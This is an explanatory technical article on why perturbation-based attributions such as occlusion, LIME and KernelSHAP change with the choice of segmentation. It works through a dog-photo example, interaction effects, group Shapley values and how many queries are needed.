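# Instability of perturbation-based feature attribution under different segmentations

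## How perturbation methods use segments

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides responsibility for one prediction of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. If an image classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog", an attribution gives each part of the photograph a score, which is positive if that part raised the probability and negative if it lowered it. People use the scores to check whether a model relies on the dog or on the lawn behind it. Many attribution methods need access to the model's internals, but perturbation-based methods need only its inputs and outputs. They hide part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes, so they work on any model. LIME is one of the best-known and most used of these methods. By January 2025, 21,343 papers had cited it, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its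 variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025).

Perturbation methods rarely hide single pixels or time points. Instead, they group pixels, time points or words into segments, and hide or keep each segment as a whole. Hiding pixels one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the model for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. Trying combinations would take far more, because d parts have 2^d combinations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for trying them all at about 20 parts. Changing one pixel is also unlikely to move the output much, because the information in an image lies mostly in relations among many pixels, as Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*. The same applies to one reading in a long sensor recording. A division of the input into non-overlapping segments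 is called a segmentation, and the standard methods complete it before the model being explained processes any perturbed input.

### From input to scores

Pihlgren and Främling describe the common procedure as five steps: segment the input, sample which segments to hide, perturb the input accordingly, collect the model's predictions, and compute the attribution.

Image segmentation usually divides an image into superpixels, patches of adjacent pixels with similar colour or brightness. LIME's image code uses the quickshift algorithm by default (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). Quickshift treats every pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and links it to the nearest point in a denser neighbourhood. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form one segment. The image and a few distance settings determine the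 number of segments, so the user does not set it directly. SLIC, the other common choice, starts from a chosen number of centres, assigns each pixel to the closest centre in colour and position, recomputes the centres and repeats until they settle. Its segments tend to follow colour edges but stay fairly compact.

For time series, the usual starting point is to divide the signal into windows of equal length, regardless of how the signal behaves at the borders. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that equal windows did as well as or better than seven other segmenters. In text, the borders fall between words or between tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads. LIME's text version treats each distinct word as one unit, so removing a word that occurs five times removes all five occurrences.

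The sampling step produces masks, which are lists with a 1 for each segment to keep and a 0 for each segment to hide. Some methods hide one segment at a time. LIME's image version keeps or hides each segment at random with equal probability. KernelSHAP's default sampler starts with the masks that hide almost nothing or almost everything, then moves towards masks that hide about half of the segments.

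Perturbation methods differ in how they hide a segment. LIME's image code fills a hidden superpixel with its own mean colour by default. Other implementations use black, grey or the mean colour of the training images, and text versions delete the word or replace it with a placeholder. Garreau and Mardaoui observe that if a superpixel is already close to its replacement colour, hiding it changes almost nothing, so its score may be near zero even when the model depends on it.

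The model being explained runs once on each perturbed input, and the number of runs is the query budget. LIME's default for images is 1,000 runs, which can cover a much larger share of the possible masks with ten segments than with a hundred. Finally, a formula turns the masks and outputs into one score per segment. Most methods give every pixel in a segment that same score, so the map cannot show differences within a segment.

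### Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP on one image

In an invented example, a classifier scores a photograph cut into four segments: a dog's head, its body, a leash and a patch of lawn. The score for "dog" is 0.1 when all four are hidden. Showing the head adds 0.3. Showing the body adds 0.4, but only if the head is also visible. The leash adds 0.1 and the lawn adds nothing, so the complete photograph scores 0.9. The head and the body interact, meaning that part of their effect occurs only when both are visible.

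Occlusion is the simplest method. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and monitored the classifier's output at each position. With fixed segments, the score of segment i is the output on the full input minus the output with that segment hidden:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Hiding the head removes its own 0.3 and the 0.4 that appears only when the head and body are both visible, so the head scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The body scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, the leash 0.1 and the lawn 0. The calculation takes five runs of the model. The four scores add up to 1.2, although the model's output for the photograph is only 0.8 higher than for the blank image, because occlusion counts the shared 0.4 once for the head and again for the body.

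LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides several segments at a time and then fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one near this input. The surrogate is normally linear: a constant plus one coefficient for each visible segment. The coefficients are the scores. LIME chooses them to minimise a weighted squared error,

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - b_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{d} b_i z_i\Big)^2 + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2$$

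where z is a mask over d segments, f(z) is the model's output on the masked input, and the last term is a small penalty on large coefficients. The weight π(z) is LIME's kernel, and it favours masks that leave most of the input intact. In the default image code, as Garreau and Mardaoui set it out, the weight of a mask that keeps k of d segments is

$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{k/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25$$

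The term in brackets is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones, although Ribeiro and colleagues name Euclidean distance for images in the original paper. For the photograph of the dog, the full image gets weight 1, masks showing three segments get 0.87, those showing two get 0.50, those showing one get 0.14, and the blank image gets almost 0. Fitting the line to all sixteen masks, without the small penalty, gives coefficients of 0.58 for the head, 0.28 for the body, 0.10 for the leash and almost 0 for the lawn.

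KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine revealing the segments one after another, in every possible order, and noting each time how much the output rises when segment i appears. The average rise is its Shapley value. Written over sets of segments instead of orders, with N for the set of all d segments and f(S) for the output when only the segments in S are visible, it is

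$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

Four segments can be added in 24 different orders. The head adds 0.7 in the 12 orders where the body is already showing and 0.3 in the other 12, so its average is 0.5. The body adds 0.4 in the 12 orders where the head came first and nothing in the rest, so its average is 0.2. The scores of all four segments do add up to 0.8, the full difference between the model's outputs for the blank image and the photograph.

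Going through every order soon becomes impossible as segments multiply. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a linear regression like LIME's returns exactly the Shapley values if it drops the penalty and gives each mask the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}$$

For four segments this comes to 0.25 for a mask with one or three visible segments and 0.125 for a mask with two. The formula gives infinite weight to the blank and the full image, so the fitted line has to pass through both. KernelSHAP runs this regression on a sample of the masks when there are too many to use them all. On the dog it can use all sixteen:

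| Segment | Occlusion | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Body | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Leash | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lawn | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Every column uses the same model, picture and segments. The columns differ only because the head and the body interact and each formula divides their joint effect differently. If the segments did not interact, all three methods would return the same numbers.

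### Comparing two explanations

Researchers often care more about the order of the scores than their size, so they compare two sets of scores using the Spearman rank correlation. It replaces each score with its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse order, and values near 0 mean little or no relation. Any two of the three columns above have a Spearman correlation of 1, even though the head's score falls from 0.70 to 0.50.

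Two explanations can correlate highly without either being faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relies on. Researchers usually test faithfulness with two curves that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed in *RISE*. The deletion curve tracks the model's output as the tester removes parts of the input one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. A good ranking makes the output drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve tracks the output as the tester restores the parts to a blank input in the same order, and a larger area is better. For the dog, deletion gives 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and insertion gives 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9.

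### Run-to-run instability and segmentation dependence

LIME and KernelSHAP usually work from a random sample of masks, so a second run on the same input with the same segments can return different scores. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros et al., 2026) measures this run-to-run instability as the average Spearman correlation between repeated runs with one fixed segmentation. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a similar test, with ten LIME runs on each of 100 photographs and the superpixels held constant. The runs agreed fairly well on the ranking of the ten strongest superpixels, with an average Kendall's W of 0.889, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. A larger query budget generally improves agreement. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeat exactly, but it only hides the sampling noise.

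Segmentation dependence is the change in an explanation when only the segments change. It can occur without run-to-run instability. Occlusion involves no random sampling, and neither did the calculations for the dog, which used every possible mask, so both would give the same results on every run. But if the photograph were segmented differently, the scores would belong to different regions and generally take different values. Telnoff and colleagues write that changing the segmentation "changes the explanation problem itself".

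Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of masks grows, but that those values depend on the superpixels. One of their test models was a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a given shape in a handwritten digit is lit. When the shape lay inside one superpixel, that superpixel received a score of about 1. When the shape was split between two superpixels, each received about 1/2, and when it was split among three, each received about 1/4. Using more masks reduces the sampling noise in these scores but does not reduce the differences between segmentations.

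*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), an early comparison of the two effects, tested how attribution methods respond to their settings on 1,735 photographs and four classifiers. Changing only LIME's random seed altered individual maps. But the insertion score, averaged over all the photographs, varied 130.5 times as much with the number of superpixels as with the seed. The gap is probably much smaller for one explanation of one picture, because averaging over so many images cancels most of the random differences between single maps. The result does show that averaging can reduce the noise from the seed without removing the differences between segmentations.

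When two runs use the same segments, researchers can compare the scores directly with a Spearman correlation. Different segmentations share few or no segments, so researchers first copy each segment's score to all its pixels or time points and then compare the resulting maps. A large segment contributes more copies of its score than a small one, so the measured agreement depends partly on segment size.

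## Why merging or splitting segments changes the scores

If the segmenter had drawn the dog's head and body as one segment, some scores would change even with the same classifier and photograph. Occlusion gives the head 0.70 and the body 0.40 when they are separate, a total of 1.10, but gives the merged segment 0.70. LIME's total falls from 0.86 to 0.70, and KernelSHAP's stays at 0.70. These calculations already use every possible mask, so a larger query budget would not remove the differences between the two segmentations. The totals differ because each method has its own rule for dividing the 0.4 that the head and body produce only in combination.

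### The output as a sum of interaction effects

Let v(S) be the model's output when the raw features in a set S are visible and replacement values fill all the other positions. Some of that output may come from single features, some from pairs that count only together, and some from larger sets. The interaction effect of a set T is what T adds beyond the effects of all the smaller sets inside it:

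$$I(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|L|}\,v(L)$$

For a single feature this is the rise in output when that feature alone appears on a blank input. For a pair it is v({a,b}) − v({a}) − v({b}) + v(∅). Game theorists call I(T) the Harsanyi dividend. Adding the effects together gives back every output exactly:

$$v(S)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{\varnothing\neq T\subseteq S}I(T)$$

With the dog's four segments as the features, the only non-zero effects are 0.3 for the head, 0.4 for the head and body together, and 0.1 for the leash. A real photograph has far too many sets of pixels to compute all their effects. The sum is still useful for theoretical analysis because these effects depend on the model and the input, not on where the segment borders fall.

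That last statement holds only if each pixel's replacement value does not depend on the segmentation. Black or a fixed grey meets this condition, but LIME's default, the mean colour of the hidden superpixel, does not.

### How each method shares an effect among segments

Hiding a segment B removes every effect whose set T contains at least one feature of B. The occlusion score is therefore

$$a_B=v(N)-v(N\setminus B)=\sum_{T\cap B\neq\varnothing}I(T)$$

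where N is the set of all features. If T touches three segments, occlusion counts its effect in full three times, once for each of them.

For KernelSHAP, let k(T) be the number of segments that T touches. When the segments appear one after another, I(T) enters the output at the moment the last of those k(T) segments appears. In a random order each of them is equally likely to be last, so each receives an equal share:

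$$\phi_B=\sum_{T\cap B\neq\varnothing}\frac{I(T)}{k(T)}$$

LIME has a similar formula when its kernel is so wide that all masks have equal weight. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that a segment's coefficient then approaches the model's average output with that segment visible minus its average output with the segment hidden. An effect I(T) contributes to this difference only when the other k(T) − 1 segments it touches are also visible. Each of those is visible in half of the masks, so the segment's share is I(T)/2^(k(T)−1), as in the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory.

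Someone could also compute Shapley values for the single features and add up those inside B. An effect then contributes in proportion to how much of its set lies in B:

$$\sum_{i\in B}\phi_i=\sum_{T\cap B\neq\varnothing}\frac{|T\cap B|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

The two Shapley formulas agree on any effect within one segment. They also agree on any effect that involves two features, because if the features are in different segments, both formulas give each segment half. This is why KernelSHAP's total for the dog's head and body did not change. When an effect involves three or more features, the formulas can divide it differently. For example, a detector might output 1 only if all 100 pixels of a shape are lit, with 99 of them in segment B and one in the neighbouring segment C. The single-pixel Shapley values add up to 0.99 in B and 0.01 in C, but KernelSHAP on the segments gives B and C one half each.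 If the border moves by one pixel so that B contains the whole shape, B scores 1 and C scores 0.

Occlusion gives consistent totals under every segmentation only if the model is additive, meaning that its features all act independently. Shapley values and LIME with a very wide kernel are also consistent for models with pairwise interactions but no larger ones. Interactions among three or more features make the totals disagree unless several of them cancel. With few segments, LIME's default kernel gives inconsistent totals even for pairwise interactions, as the fall from 0.86 to 0.70 shows.

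### Three pixels, and an object in pieces

The smallest case in which Shapley values depend on the segmentation has three pixels. A model outputs 1 if a, b and c are all visible and 0 otherwise, so its only effect is I({a,b,c}) = 1. With each pixel as its own segment, all three score 1/3. If a and b form one segment, that segment scores 1/2, less than the 2/3 its pixels had together, and c rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The model, the pixel c and its replacement value are unchanged, but c now shares the effect with one other segment instead of two.

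With wide-kernel LIME, merging a and b raises c's score from 1/4 to 1/2. The merged segment also scores 1/2, which equals the combined score of a and b before the merge, so checking that segment alone would show no disagreement. Occlusion instead gives c a score of 1 under both segmentations, because hiding c has the same result whether or not a and b are merged, but the total for a and b drops from 2 to 1.

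Suppose the segmenter cuts an object into p parts, and the outputs of two models depend only on that object. The first model outputs 1 only if the entire object is visible. The second outputs 1 if any part of it is visible, as a classifier might if it could recognise a dog from the head or the body alone.

| Parts p | Occlusion, model needs all | Occlusion, model needs any | Shapley, either model | LIME with a wide kernel, either model |
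|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Each number is the score of one part. In the first model, which requires every part, hiding any part brings the output to 0, so occlusion gives each part a score of 1. In the second model, the remaining parts are enough when p is 2 or more, so occlusion gives each part a score of 0. The Shapley value is 1/p in both models because the parts are interchangeable and their scores must add up to 1. For LIME, a part changes the output of the first model only when the other p − 1 parts are all visible, and that of the second only when they are all hidden. Each case is one of the 2^(p−1) possible masks of the other parts.

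Splitting a segment can also change the ranking. Suppose a patch of background adds 0.3 to the model's output whatever else is visible. If the object is a single segment, it scores 1 and ranks above the background under all three methods. If it is split into four, each part scores 0.25 with KernelSHAP or 0.125 with wide-kernel LIME, and ranks below the background. A user who looks only at the highest-ranked segment would conclude that the model relies mainly on the background, although the object as a whole still contributes more than three times as much.

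### LIME on shape detectors and linear models

Garreau and Mardaoui obtained exact limits for LIME without assuming a wide kernel. Their shape detector is a case of the needs-all model above. With black as the replacement value, and a shape that touches p of the d superpixels, each of those p superpixels approaches the score

$$\beta_j=\frac{\big(\sigma_1+\sigma_2+(p-1)\sigma_3\big)\,\alpha_p+(d-p)\,\sigma_3\,\alpha_{p+1}}{c_d}$$

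Here α_p is an average over random masks. It counts a mask only if p given superpixels are all visible, and weights it by LIME's kernel. The three σ values and c_d are computed from α_0, α_1 and α_2, so they depend only on d and the kernel width. The formula depends on the shape only through p, the number of superpixels it touches, and not directly on its size or form.

As the kernel widens, α_p tends to 1/2^p, c_d to 1/4, and the three σ values to −1/2, 1 and 0. Substituting these into the formula gives 1/2^(p−1), the last column of the table. Garreau and Mardaoui note that a score halves even when only a tiny piece of the shape falls into a second superpixel. In their test on a handwritten MNIST digit, they ran LIME five times with 1,000 masks for each position of the shape, and the coefficients clustered around these predictions.

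A linear model multiplies each pixel value ξ_u by a coefficient λ_u and adds up the results. For such a model, superpixel J_j approaches

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$$

where ξ̄_u is the replacement value of pixel u. The kernel width has no influence. With black as the replacement, the score of two merged superpixels is simply the sum of their scores, as it should be for an additive model. In a second test on a digit, one superpixel lay where the model's coefficients were large but all its pixels were black already. It scored 0, as the formula predicts.

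The formula also shows a problem with LIME's default replacement, which sets each pixel to its segment's mean colour. Suppose a linear model takes two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.8 and coefficients 1 and 3. As separate segments, each pixel already equals its segment's mean, so both score 0. Merged, they have a mean of 0.5, and the segment scores 1 × (−0.3) + 3 × 0.3 = 0.6. The total changes even though the model has no interactions, because merging changes the replacement values. Superpixels group similar colours, so the effect is small within a uniform patch, but it can be large where a segment crosses a strong edge.

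Real networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui tried a linear approximation. They replaced the λ coefficients with the model's gradient, averaged along a straight path between the original image and its replacement image. The formula then gives each superpixel the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients, which are per-pixel scores computed from those averaged gradients. As long as the replacement image stays fixed, merging superpixels adds their scores. Close agreement between these sums and LIME's scores would therefore suggest that LIME is nearly additive in practice.

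The Jaccard index can measure how well LIME and the additive approximation agree on the five superpixels with the highest positive scores. It divides the number of superpixels the two lists share by the number that appear in either list. On 1,000 small colour images from CIFAR-10, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On 1,000 larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Two lists of five that share three superpixels have an index of 0.43, and random choice would give about 0.05. For the large networks, then, the additive approximation finds roughly half of LIME's top superpixels. Interactions are a likely reason for the mismatch, but LIME's sampling noise also lowers the overlap. The comparison applies only to smooth models. A random forest, for example, has a gradient of zero everywhere,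 so its integrated gradients are also zero.

### Patch occlusion as a Taylor expansion

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, derive the occlusion formula from a Taylor expansion. This expansion writes a smooth function as a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a derivative at a chosen starting point by distances from that point. They start from the blank input and prove that the terms involving exactly the features in T add up to the Harsanyi dividend I(T). In their account, as in the formula above, the score from occluding a patch is the sum of the separate effects of its pixels and all interactions that involve at least one of those pixels. They criticize occlusion for giving every pixel in the patch this same score, since a pixel's score can then include interactions that don't involve it.

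An earlier paper by Deng, Zou and colleagues, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), appears to contradict this because it lists only the interactions inside the patch. It leaves out the others because it expands around the full input, not the blank one. Occluding one patch leaves the other patches unchanged, so any term that links the patch to another is multiplied by a distance of zero and vanishes, as the proof in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) shows.

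Both expansions give the same score. In the expansion from the blank image, the dog's head has an effect of 0.3 on its own and shares an effect of 0.4 with the body. In the expansion from the full photograph, where the body is already visible, the head has a single effect of 0.7, because the slope there includes the interaction with the body. The 2021 account therefore does not imply that patch occlusion ignores the patch's surroundings.

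The 2023 paper also sets out three requirements for a fair attribution. A feature's own effect should go entirely to that feature, an interaction should go only to the features involved, and their shares should add up to the whole interaction. Occlusion fails the last requirement because it counts interactions repeatedly, while the Shapley value satisfies all three. But these requirements apply only after someone has decided what counts as a feature. One of the paper's example models recognises a study room. It outputs 3 if a book is present and adds 2 if a desk, a lamp and the book are all present. The Shapley value of the book is 3⅔. If a segmenter put the desk and the lamp into one segment, the book would score 4, and the attribution would still satisfy all three requirements.

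### Testing whether a group is a sound unit

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, address how to recognise which groupings suit a model better, if some do. They define a conflict of attributions as a difference between a group's score under one partition and the sum of its members' separate scores under another. They argue that such conflicts are a natural property of models and that methods should explain them rather than eliminate them.

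Their analysis uses two kinds of effect. An AND effect needs all its features to be visible, as in the phrase "raining cats and dogs", and an OR effect needs only one of them. Writing I(T) for the sum of both kinds, they split the members' Shapley values into two parts:

$$\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i=\underbrace{\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}I(T)}_{\text{shared}}+\underbrace{\sum_{\substack{T\cap S\neq\varnothing\\ T\not\supseteq S}}\frac{|T\cap S|}{|T|}I(T)}_{\text{conflicting}}$$

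The shared part comes from effects that involve the whole group, and Zheng and colleagues use it as the group's score. The conflicting part comes from effects that involve only some of the group's members.

This split gives three tests, each scored from 0 to 1. The first, R, takes one member of the group and compares the sizes of the two parts of its Shapley value. The second, R′, does the same but adds up the absolute values of the individual effects, so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel. The third, Q, applies the second calculation to the whole group. Values near 1 mean that the model uses the group mostly as a unit.

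Zheng and colleagues first trained small networks to imitate 20 functions with known interactions. Q averaged 0.948 for groups that every relevant interaction contained in full, 0.590 for groups that some interactions contained in full and others only in part, and 0.013 for groups that interactions contained only in part. The tests can therefore recover a known structure.

The text experiments used BERT-large and LLaMA, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The phrase "mesmerizing performances" had a Q of 0.743 in BERT-large and 0.746 in LLaMA. The pair "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in two, had a Q of 0.425 in BERT-large. The image experiments used VGG-11 and ResNet-20, with pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10 divided into 8 by 8 regions. Groups of regions that formed a recognisable part, such as the head of a horse, scored high, and random groups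 scored low. These examples agree with intuition, but people chose the phrases and regions by hand, so the results do not show how often ordinary words or superpixels would score high.

The last experiment used KataGo, a strong Go program. Professional players selected ten stones from a position, and the researchers computed the interactions among those stones and the scores of groups of them. Five expert players then compared the groups with their own understanding of the game. Some groups did not match human intuition, and the players said they had learned something new from them. The groups that people find natural therefore do not always match the groups that the model treats as units. All the experiments on real tasks used only ten words, regions or stones at a time, because the number of masks doubles with each additional one.

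These results are hard to apply to LIME or KernelSHAP because the group score of Zheng and colleagues is a new quantity, not the Shapley value that the group would have if it were merged into one segment. In a model that adds the values of a and b, no effect involves both features, so the group {a,b} has a group score of 0 and a Q of 0. Yet merging a and b does no harm, since the Shapley value of the merged segment equals the sum of the two separate ones. In the three-pixel model, the only effect contains both a and b, so Q is 1 and the group score is 2/3, the same as the sum for the separate pixels. There is no conflict by these tests, but KernelSHAP gives the merged segment 1/2, and the score of c also changes.

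Q therefore measures whether a model uses a group as a unit, which helps when choosing segments. It does not predict whether KernelSHAP's scores will stay the same after a merge, because that depends on how 1/k(T) compares with the share of T that lies in the segment.

### Whether each segmentation asks its own question

One reply to this is that the scores do not really conflict. When a, b and c are separate segments, the question is how to divide the output among three contributors. Merging a and b changes the question to how to divide the output between two, which may have a different correct answer.

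The theory of group Shapley values supports this reply. In *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024) use these values to divide the difference between two economies among groups of economic parameters. Following Faruk Gul's 1989 definition, they take a partition as given and apply the Shapley formula with whole groups as the players. KernelSHAP does the same with superpixels. Only the resulting scores satisfy the usual fairness conditions for that partition, so each segmentation has exactly one correct set of Shapley scores. The groups also determine which outputs enter the calculation. In one of the paper's examples, five features form the groups {1}, {2,3} and {4,5}, and the calculation never uses the output with feature 2 visible and feature 3 hidden.

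Sometimes it is clearly better to score features as a group. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) describes a credit model with two features for late payments and one for income. A bank can record payments less than three months late and more than three months late, or it can record the total and the number more than three months late. Both versions contain the same information, and the model gives the same prediction. For one borrower, however, the summed Shapley values of the two late-payment features are about 1/2 in the first version and about 2/3 in the second. When the two features are scored as one group, the score is the same in both versions. In another of the paper's examples, the number of late payments rises and the summed Shapley values for late payments fall from 1.33 to 1.16, while the group score stays at 1.00. A bank that wants to know how much a borrower's payment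 record matters should therefore score the late-payment features as a group, since the way they are split is an arbitrary recording choice.

The example works because someone knew beforehand that the two features describe the same thing. Superpixels and time windows rarely have that justification. Quickshift draws segment borders without considering the model or the user's question, so a slightly different distance setting can split the dog's body in two even though the question hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues note that no theory settles whether the units should be pixels or regions in an image, or words or tokens in a text.

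The reply also works better for some methods than for others. The occlusion score of a segment depends only on what lies inside that segment, so it measures the same thing however the rest of the image is divided. But LIME and KernelSHAP scores depend on every border in the image, because k(T) counts all the segments that an interaction touches. Two users can therefore hide the same region, with the same model and replacement value, and get different scores because their segmenters divided the background differently, which few people looking at a heat map would expect.

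Reading the scores as a map of pixels causes a further problem. With a and b merged in the three-pixel model, copying the segment score to each pixel gives all three pixels 1/2. Dividing the segment score among its pixels gives a and b 1/4 each, so c looks twice as important as either, even though the model treats all three identically. The score of 1/2 is correct for the merged segment, but any difference between a and c on the map comes from the segmentation alone.

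## How the number of segments limits what sampling can recover

The calculations for the dog used all sixteen masks. An image with 50 segments has about 10^15 masks, so LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on a small random sample of them and estimate the scores from the outputs. Finer segmentation changes the values that the estimates approach as the sample grows. It also moves each run's estimates further from those values, because the regression has more coefficients to estimate from the same number of outputs.

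### Where the noise comes from

Most classifiers are deterministic, so the same masked image always gives the same output. If that output were exactly a constant plus a fixed amount for each visible segment, slightly more masks than segments would be enough to determine every coefficient, and all runs would agree. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show that a regression needs at least as many independent masks as there are segments. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), KernelSHAP is also exact in this case once it has enough independent masks.

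The noise comes from interactions. A linear surrogate cannot reproduce them, so each output differs from the fitted value by some leftover amount, and a new sample of masks brings different leftovers. If LIME gives n random masks equal weight, the variance of one score is roughly

$$\frac{4s^2}{n-d}$$

where d is the number of segments and s² is the variance of the leftovers. With 1,000 masks, going from 10 segments to about 500 doubles this variance even if s² stays the same, and 900 segments make it ten times as large. Once d reaches n, the outputs no longer determine the coefficients, and only LIME's penalty on large coefficients singles out one solution.

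Finer segments usually also make the surrogate fit worse. Take the detector that outputs 1 only if an entire object is visible. When the object lies in p segments and all masks have equal weight, the best linear surrogate accounts for p/(2^p − 1) of the variance in the output. That is all of it for one piece, 27% for four and 1% for ten. Suppose the object always takes up a tenth of the segments and the budget is 1,000 masks:

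| Segments | Pieces of the object | Score of each piece | Typical error of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.125 | 0.013 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |

At 100 segments the error is as large as the score. On average, only one random mask in 1,024 shows all ten pieces, and in 38% of runs none of the 1,000 masks shows all ten. LIME's default kernel gives more weight to masks that hide little, but LIME doesn't sample them more often. KernelSHAP would do better on this detector because it samples many masks that hide almost nothing. The detector is an extreme case, since real classifiers usually still respond when part of an object is missing.

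### How many queries are enough

Garreau and Mardaoui proved how many masks are sufficient for LIME, without its penalty term, to come close to its limit. For a model whose output never exceeds M in size, the scores are within ε of the limit with probability at least 1 − η if, up to a numerical constant,

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \max(M,M^2)\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where ν is the kernel width. Doubling the number of segments multiplies the d^7 term by 128. But this is an upper bound on the number of masks LIME needs, and a very loose one. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential term alone is about 6 × 10^27, so an image with 100 superpixels would need more than 10^41 masks. LIME's default of 1,000 was nevertheless enough in Garreau and Mardaoui's own digit test. They describe the control that the theorem gives as quite poor when d is large or ν is small.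 The bound proves that LIME settles down eventually, but it is no help in choosing a budget.

Newer results for closely related regressions are much tighter. Liu and colleagues analysed an unweighted regression on masks that show each segment with probability one half, which is essentially LIME with a very wide kernel and no penalty. They proved that on the order of d log d queries are enough for a fixed level of accuracy. Under this bound, going from 50 to 100 segments takes about 2.4 times as many queries. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) obtained the same growth rate for Shapley values with Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that draws its masks differently. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large sets of visible segments, while Leverage SHAP gives every set size the same total probability. Tyler Chen and colleagues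 have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

The accuracy in these two theorems is relative to how well a linear model fits. In both, the squared error of the estimated scores is at most

$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

where γ compares what the best linear fit leaves over with what it captures. If γ stays constant as the segments get smaller, d log d describes the cost. If the smaller segments cut through interactions, γ rises and the same accuracy takes more queries. In the detector above, γ nearly doubles with each additional piece once the object is in many pieces. Musco and Witter also found in their experiments that the error of every regression-based estimator grew with γ.

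In those experiments, at an ordinary budget of ten queries per feature, the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library had a median relative squared error of between 0.2% and 1.6% on seven tabular datasets, and Leverage SHAP had one of between 0.01% and 0.9%. The explained models were ensembles of shallow decision trees, in which each tree can combine only a few features, so an image network may well need more queries per segment.

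### The explanation as a message

All these guarantees concern particular estimators. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) ask whether any method could recover an explanation from a given number of queries. They treat the procedure as communication over a noisy channel. The explanation is the message, the masks are the channel's inputs, the model's outputs are the channel's outputs, and LIME or KernelSHAP is the decoder that estimates the message from them.

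Their channel is a linear model with random noise. A query with mask z returns the sum of the true scores of the visible segments, plus noise:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Phi_i z_i+\text{noise}$$

Here Φ_i is the true score of segment i, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². In the main case only k of the d scores differ from zero, and the decoder has to identify which k. If every set of k segments is equally likely beforehand, the message contains

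$$H=\log_2\binom{d}{k}$$

bits of information, a quantity known as its entropy. Dividing it by the number of queries n gives the explanation rate R, the number of bits that each query would have to supply on average.

A query can supply only a limited number of bits. With Gaussian scores, a query with mask z conveys

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\sum_i \Phi_i z_i)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

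bits about the scores. If the signal and the noise have equal variance, this is half a bit. The capacity C is the highest average that any way of choosing masks can achieve.

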